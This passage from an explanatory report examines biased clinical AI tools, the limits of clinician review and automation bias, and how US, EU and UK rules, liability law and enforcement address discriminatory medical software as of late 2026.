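Clinicians override 7% of recommendations in both groups, but they catch 60% of the errors in group A and only 20% in group B. As a result, they act on wrong advice for 2% of patients in group A and 12% in group B. To detect this difference, the hospital has to check which recommendations were wrong in at least a sample of accepted and overridden cases from each group.

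The design of the software also affects how often clinicians override it. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for psychologists, logs every decision. Accepting its recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires an additional statement. This requirement is meant to discourage impulsive changes, but it also makes accepting wrong advice easier than rejecting it. Gitau instead recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm a recommendation before it enters the record, and that disagreeing be easy.

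Even when the software is good, disagreeing with it can bring a doctor extra work and legal risk. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must reassure the patient and document why a biopsy is unnecessary, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the advice is safer for the doctor but may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

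Patients can catch some errors if the hospital tells them that software influenced a decision and gives them a way to have someone reconsider it. The man with the fever might mention a recent infection that isn't in his record and ask for a blood culture. But patients can't ask for a test they have never heard of, and people with little time or trust in the hospital may be less likely to complain. A low number of complaints from a group therefore doesn't show that the model treats that group well.

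Reports from many hospitals could still reveal a problem. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a *JAMA* Summit report that calls for monitoring AI tools in a way similar to drug surveillance, and for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility for them. The case for tracking overrides by group and for patient appeals rests on argument, as neither has comparable experimental evidence.

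### Can human review make a biased model safe?

Some researchers think hospitals and developers expect too much of the clinician who checks the model. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on this check shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) also consider vigilance unreliable and propose designs that support it. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins's business school, calls the burden on physicians "immense, almost superhuman" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025).

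One reason is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a similar effect among radiologists at one practice. They missed more cancers when cancer cases were added to their ordinary breast screening than when they read a test set where cancers were common.

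These experiments concern targets in images, but if reviewers miss AI errors at similar rates, a more accurate model could make them worse at protecting a minority. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients and reviewers miss 16% of its errors, so 16 errors per 1,000 patients go uncaught. Developers then cut the overall error rate to 1%, and reviewers become less alert and miss 30% of errors. Only three errors per 1,000 patients now go uncaught, so most patients are safer. But if the error rate stays at 10% for one small group, reviewers will miss 30 errors per 1,000 patients in that group, almost twice as many as before.

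A single clinician also sees too few patients to notice a group pattern. Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of patients in group A and 4% in group B, and a doctor uses it for 100 patients from group B each year. She can expect four errors, compared with two at group A's rate. Even if she recognised all four, she couldn't tell whether the model was worse for group B, because a model with a 2% error rate would produce four or more errors in about one year out of seven by chance. Someone would have to combine the results of many doctors to find the pattern. Across fifty such doctors, there would be about 200 errors in 5,000 patients instead of 100, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

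The main reply is that clinicians have information about a patient that the model lacks. AHRQ describes the ideal as the efficiency of AI combined with human judgement and awareness of context. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but notes that studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Written cases supply the relevant facts, whereas in a hospital a doctor may notice that a patient looks much worse than the readings suggest, or learn that he stopped taking his medicine because he couldn't afford it.

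This knowledge can help a doctor correct a wrong score even if she doesn't know the model is biased. It helps less when the sign of illness is subtle, when she is rushed or when she misjudges the same patients as the model. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that a scholar named Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited oversight roles for now, with training and support, and eventually requiring AI that is safe without their constant supervision. Under such an arrangement, a doctor could check whether the advice fits her patient, while the hospital and developer remained responsible for finding out whether the model works equally well for every group.

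## What do laws and regulators require?

The European Union has written rules for every step of the loop, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The United States bans discrimination through clinical decision tools, but in 2026 federal agencies narrowed three sets of rules that could help prevent or prove it. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | Step of the loop | Status |
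|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools (US) | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Use of the model in care | In force, with its last duties applying since May 2025 |
| Disclosure rule for health-record software (US) | Developers of certified software | Data, model and monitoring | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| Medical device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (US) | Developers of software that counts as a device | Model, clinician's reliance and retraining | In force, with looser guidance since January 2026 |
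| AI Act (EU) | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Data, model, clinician and monitoring | Adopted in 2024, but applies to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest |
| Equality Act (UK) | Health services, with extra duties for public bodies | Use of the model in care | In force since 2010 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (US) | Hospitals | Model, clinician and monitoring | Voluntary guidance, issued in September 2025 |

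### The American ban on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about "patient care decision support tools", known as § 92.210. The government's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), still contained the rule in July 2026. An organisation covered by it must:

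- not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools;
- make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics;
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties on May 1, 2025. All three cover tools of any kind, including paper ones, so they apply to the old race-adjusted kidney formula as well as to neural networks.

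These duties fall on hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices and insurers that receive HHS funding, on HHS itself and on the insurance marketplaces set up under the Act. They usually do not cover a company that only sells software to hospitals. The hospital therefore has to look for discrimination in a model it did not build and often cannot inspect.

Whether the second duty applies depends on a model's inputs, not its errors. The care-management model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and then reduce any risk of discrimination from its use, including racial discrimination. A chest X-ray model that receives only the image can often work out a patient's race, but it is unclear whether the image counts as an input that "measures" race. If it doesn't, the hospital must still not discriminate through the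 model, but has no specific duty to look into it.

The rule does not list income, housing or insurance among its prohibited grounds for discrimination. When a language model recommends more scans for richer patients, this breaks the rule only if it also discriminates on a listed ground, such as race.

The rule does not define "reasonable efforts". When HHS issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* adds that the rule is not meant to hinder the use of such tools. Hospitals do not have to run a subgroup audit or meet a minimum accuracy for each group. A small hospital might comply by reading the developer's documents and acting on any warning in them.

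If an organisation discriminates, HHS can order it to remedy the effects, including for former patients. HHS can suspend or end the funding of an organisation that does not comply.

### Must discrimination be intentional?

A biased model usually harms a group without anyone intending it, so the legal question is disparate impact rather than disparate treatment. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and for decades HHS regulations under Title VI also covered policies with a discriminatory effect. In 2026 HHS issued a final rule that ended the disparate impact test, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

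Under the old test, the care-management model's racial gap could be grounds for a case against the hospital, which would then have to justify the model. If HHS must find intent, it has to show that the hospital treated patients differently because of their race.

How far this affects § 92.210 is unsettled. Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination and its enforcement procedures from Title VI, so HHS could read the two laws the same way. But a duty to look for risks in purchased software makes little sense if only deliberate discrimination counts, because few hospitals set out to buy a biased model. An intent test could also discourage audits, because a hospital that measured a gap and kept using the model would look more culpable than one that never checked.

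States disagree about disparate impact. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, maintain that civil rights laws still prohibit unjustified disparate impact and that federal agencies cannot change laws passed by Congress. Texas's AI law, by contrast, bans AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The law, in force since January 2026, also requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

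Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision, and the software must not discriminate.

### The end of the disclosure rule

To judge whether a model is likely to discriminate, a hospital needs to know how the developer built and tested it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to provide this information about the predictive tools they supply. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 required items, which together are often called a "model card". They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to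 manage the tool's risks.

AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that hospitals could use the model card to assess whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The rule covered a large part of the market, since most hospitals with predictive AI use models from the supplier of their electronic health records.

On October 26, 2026, the HHS office for health technology (ONC) issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had originally proposed dropping 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying record software, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule drops only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final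 rule*. ONC still went ahead with its proposal to remove the model card requirement.

The repeal also affects § 92.210, because HHS had planned to consider developers' disclosures when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable. From December 28, hospitals will have to obtain that information through their contracts, and a hospital that does not ask may never learn that a tool needs attention. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools built into record software are also exempt from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The non-discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools.

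### The FDA and automation bias

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion rules out software that analyses medical images, so chest X-ray models remain devices. Another requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and do not rely mainly on the software. Exempt software can go on sale without the FDA checking whether it works, for any group of patients.

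On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. Under the old guidance, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's decision or effectively makes it. The FDA reasoned that clinicians in a hurry are more prone to automation bias. The new guidance removes most of that language but treats urgency as a factor under the fourth criterion, which concerns independent review. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains that urgency still makes software more likely to count as a device.

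Law firms have described this change differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias, but this seems true only of the third criterion. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the guidance still warns of clinicians over-relying on software, especially when time is short. The FDA therefore still addresses automation bias, but as a factor to weigh instead of a firm rule. This is not quite certain, because the National Law Review found one remaining passage, possibly left in by oversight, in which software for urgent decisions fails the third criterion.

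The FDA also decided not to enforce its device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This could matter for discriminatory advice, given how clinicians in the crisis hotline experiment responded to a biased model's instructions.

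Sources also disagree about how much the FDA has relaxed its position. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes no fundamental shift, while Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a significant relaxation. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size.

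Retraining falls under separate rules. A developer whose software counts as a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including retraining, and can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA can therefore ask in advance how the developer will keep a model from learning from its own outputs, but exempt software does not go through this review.

### Europe's rules for the whole loop

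The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most AI that diagnoses patients as high-risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems match the steps of the loop unusually closely:

- **Data (Article 10).** Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
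- **Clinician (Article 14).** Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- **Retraining (Article 15).** If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.
- **Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72).** Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee the system and must watch how it performs. Developers must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

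Some of these duties may achieve less than intended. Article 15 covers systems that keep learning in use, but developers usually retrain clinical models at intervals and then release a new version. For those models, the duty to examine data under Article 10 matters more. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, yet the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. The Act also requires high-quality data but, as Gitau notes, does not explain what quality means when experts disagree about the right label.

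As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2, 2028, at the latest. Device makers do not yet have to comply under either timetable. The Act separately lists software for triaging emergency patients. The duties were originally set to apply to that software from August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying this until December 2, 2027, at the latest.

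### The United Kingdom and voluntary standards

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Clinical AI there falls under medical device law and the Equality Act 2010. Since June 2025, medical device law has placed stricter duties on manufacturers to monitor their products in use. The Equality Act bans indirect discrimination, in which a practice that applies to everyone disadvantages a group, such as people of a particular race or sex, without adequate justification. A hospital's use of a biased model could count as indirect discrimination even if nobody intended harm.

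Public bodies, including NHS hospitals, must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition software, because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret, but this did not excuse the police. The same duty applies to an NHS hospital that buys a model without asking how it performs for different groups.

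In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance. It recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for bias, monitor them once they are in use, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. Hospitals did not have to follow it to keep their accreditation, but lawyers could cite such guidance in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

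### Who answers for biased advice?

Suppose the man with the fever, whose doctor ordered no blood culture because the software underestimated his risk, becomes seriously ill and sues in an American court.

His doctor is the easiest person to sue. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have ordered a culture for a patient with his symptoms. If so, the low score is unlikely to be a good defense. If his symptoms were vague and many good doctors would have sent him home, she may not have been negligent.

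The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. The man could also argue that the hospital itself was careless because it bought the software without asking for results by race, or kept using it after staff reported missed infections. He could also complain to HHS under § 92.210 without proving that the software caused his illness.

The developer is often the hardest party to hold liable. American courts have not settled whether software is a "product" subject to strict product liability, and the developer can argue that a trained doctor made the final decision. Its contract with the hospital may also shift the cost of claims to the hospital.

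The man would also have to show that the bias probably caused his injury. Suppose an audit finds that the software misses 15 of every 100 infections in Black patients and 10 of every 100 in white patients. If it had worked as well for Black patients as for white patients, it would still have missed about ten of those 15 infections. So the chance that the racial gap explains any one Black patient's missed infection is only one in three, and civil courts generally require more than one in two. Among 10,000 infected Black patients, the gap would cause 500 extra missed infections, yet no single patient could prove with these figures that it caused theirs. If the software missed 30 of every 100 infections in Black patients, the chance would rise to two in three. Individual lawsuits are therefore poorly suited to moderate disparities, even those that affect many patients, and regulators or group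 claims have to address them.

European law makes it easier to sue developers. Under a directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable if a defect injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The directive covers injury but not discrimination alone, so a patient who was treated unequally but not harmed would have no claim under it. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. Gitau argues that the AI Act leaves open whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer should be responsible when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation.

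### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public enforcement action under § 92.210 over a biased clinical model. HHS does enforce Section 1557 in other areas. In September, for example, it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Section 1557 and Title VI through its admissions practices (HHS, 2026).

State regulators have come closest to bringing a case about algorithmic bias in care. In October 2019, soon after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary had made the care-management model. They told the company to show that the model was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, over claims that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. Pieces denied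 wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the software's limits. The settlement shows that consumer protection law can apply to a developer that § 92.210 does not cover, although the case did not concern discrimination.

A rule on kidney transplants has had the clearest effect. In 2022, the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function for its waiting list. The next year, it told them to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. This worked because the error was a known number in a known formula, so hospitals could calculate how much time each patient had lost. Errors in machine-learning models are rarely so simple to correct.

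Medicare's WISeR pilot shows what regulators can find when they check AI in use. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic, records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that in the first three months Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The records do not show whether these mistakes affected some groups more than others.

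### Stricter duties or fewer

ONC's reasons for dropping the model cards were that clinicians rarely opened them, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. ONC's head, Tom Keane, wants certification to "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the January guidance, presented that guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Senator Bill Cassidy had objected that the stricter 2022 version went against the law Congress passed. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5, though its statement does not mention the model cards.

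Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, so it mattered little that doctors seldom opened the cards. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because a single careful reader on a purchasing committee can protect thousands of patients.

The argument about cost is harder to assess. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, and it is not evidence that disclosure kept any useful tool from patients. Supporters of disclosure also lack evidence, since nobody has shown that model cards, which were required for less than two years, reduced a disparity in care.

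Delay can also harm disadvantaged patients. Like withdrawing a model, keeping one out of use leaves every group worse off if the model helps them all, even unequally. Disclosure is less open to this objection than a ban or a minimum standard, because a hospital can read about a model's weakness and still use the model with extra checks.

With fewer federal requirements, more depends on hospitals. Runquist argues that their leaders have the most direct influence over whether AI narrows or widens disparities, because they decide what to buy and how to monitor it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts, ask for them again with each update, and keep records of the outputs their staff reverse. Small rural hospitals have less power than large systems to insist on such terms and fewer staff to read vendors' answers, so their patients may lose the most from the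 repeal.
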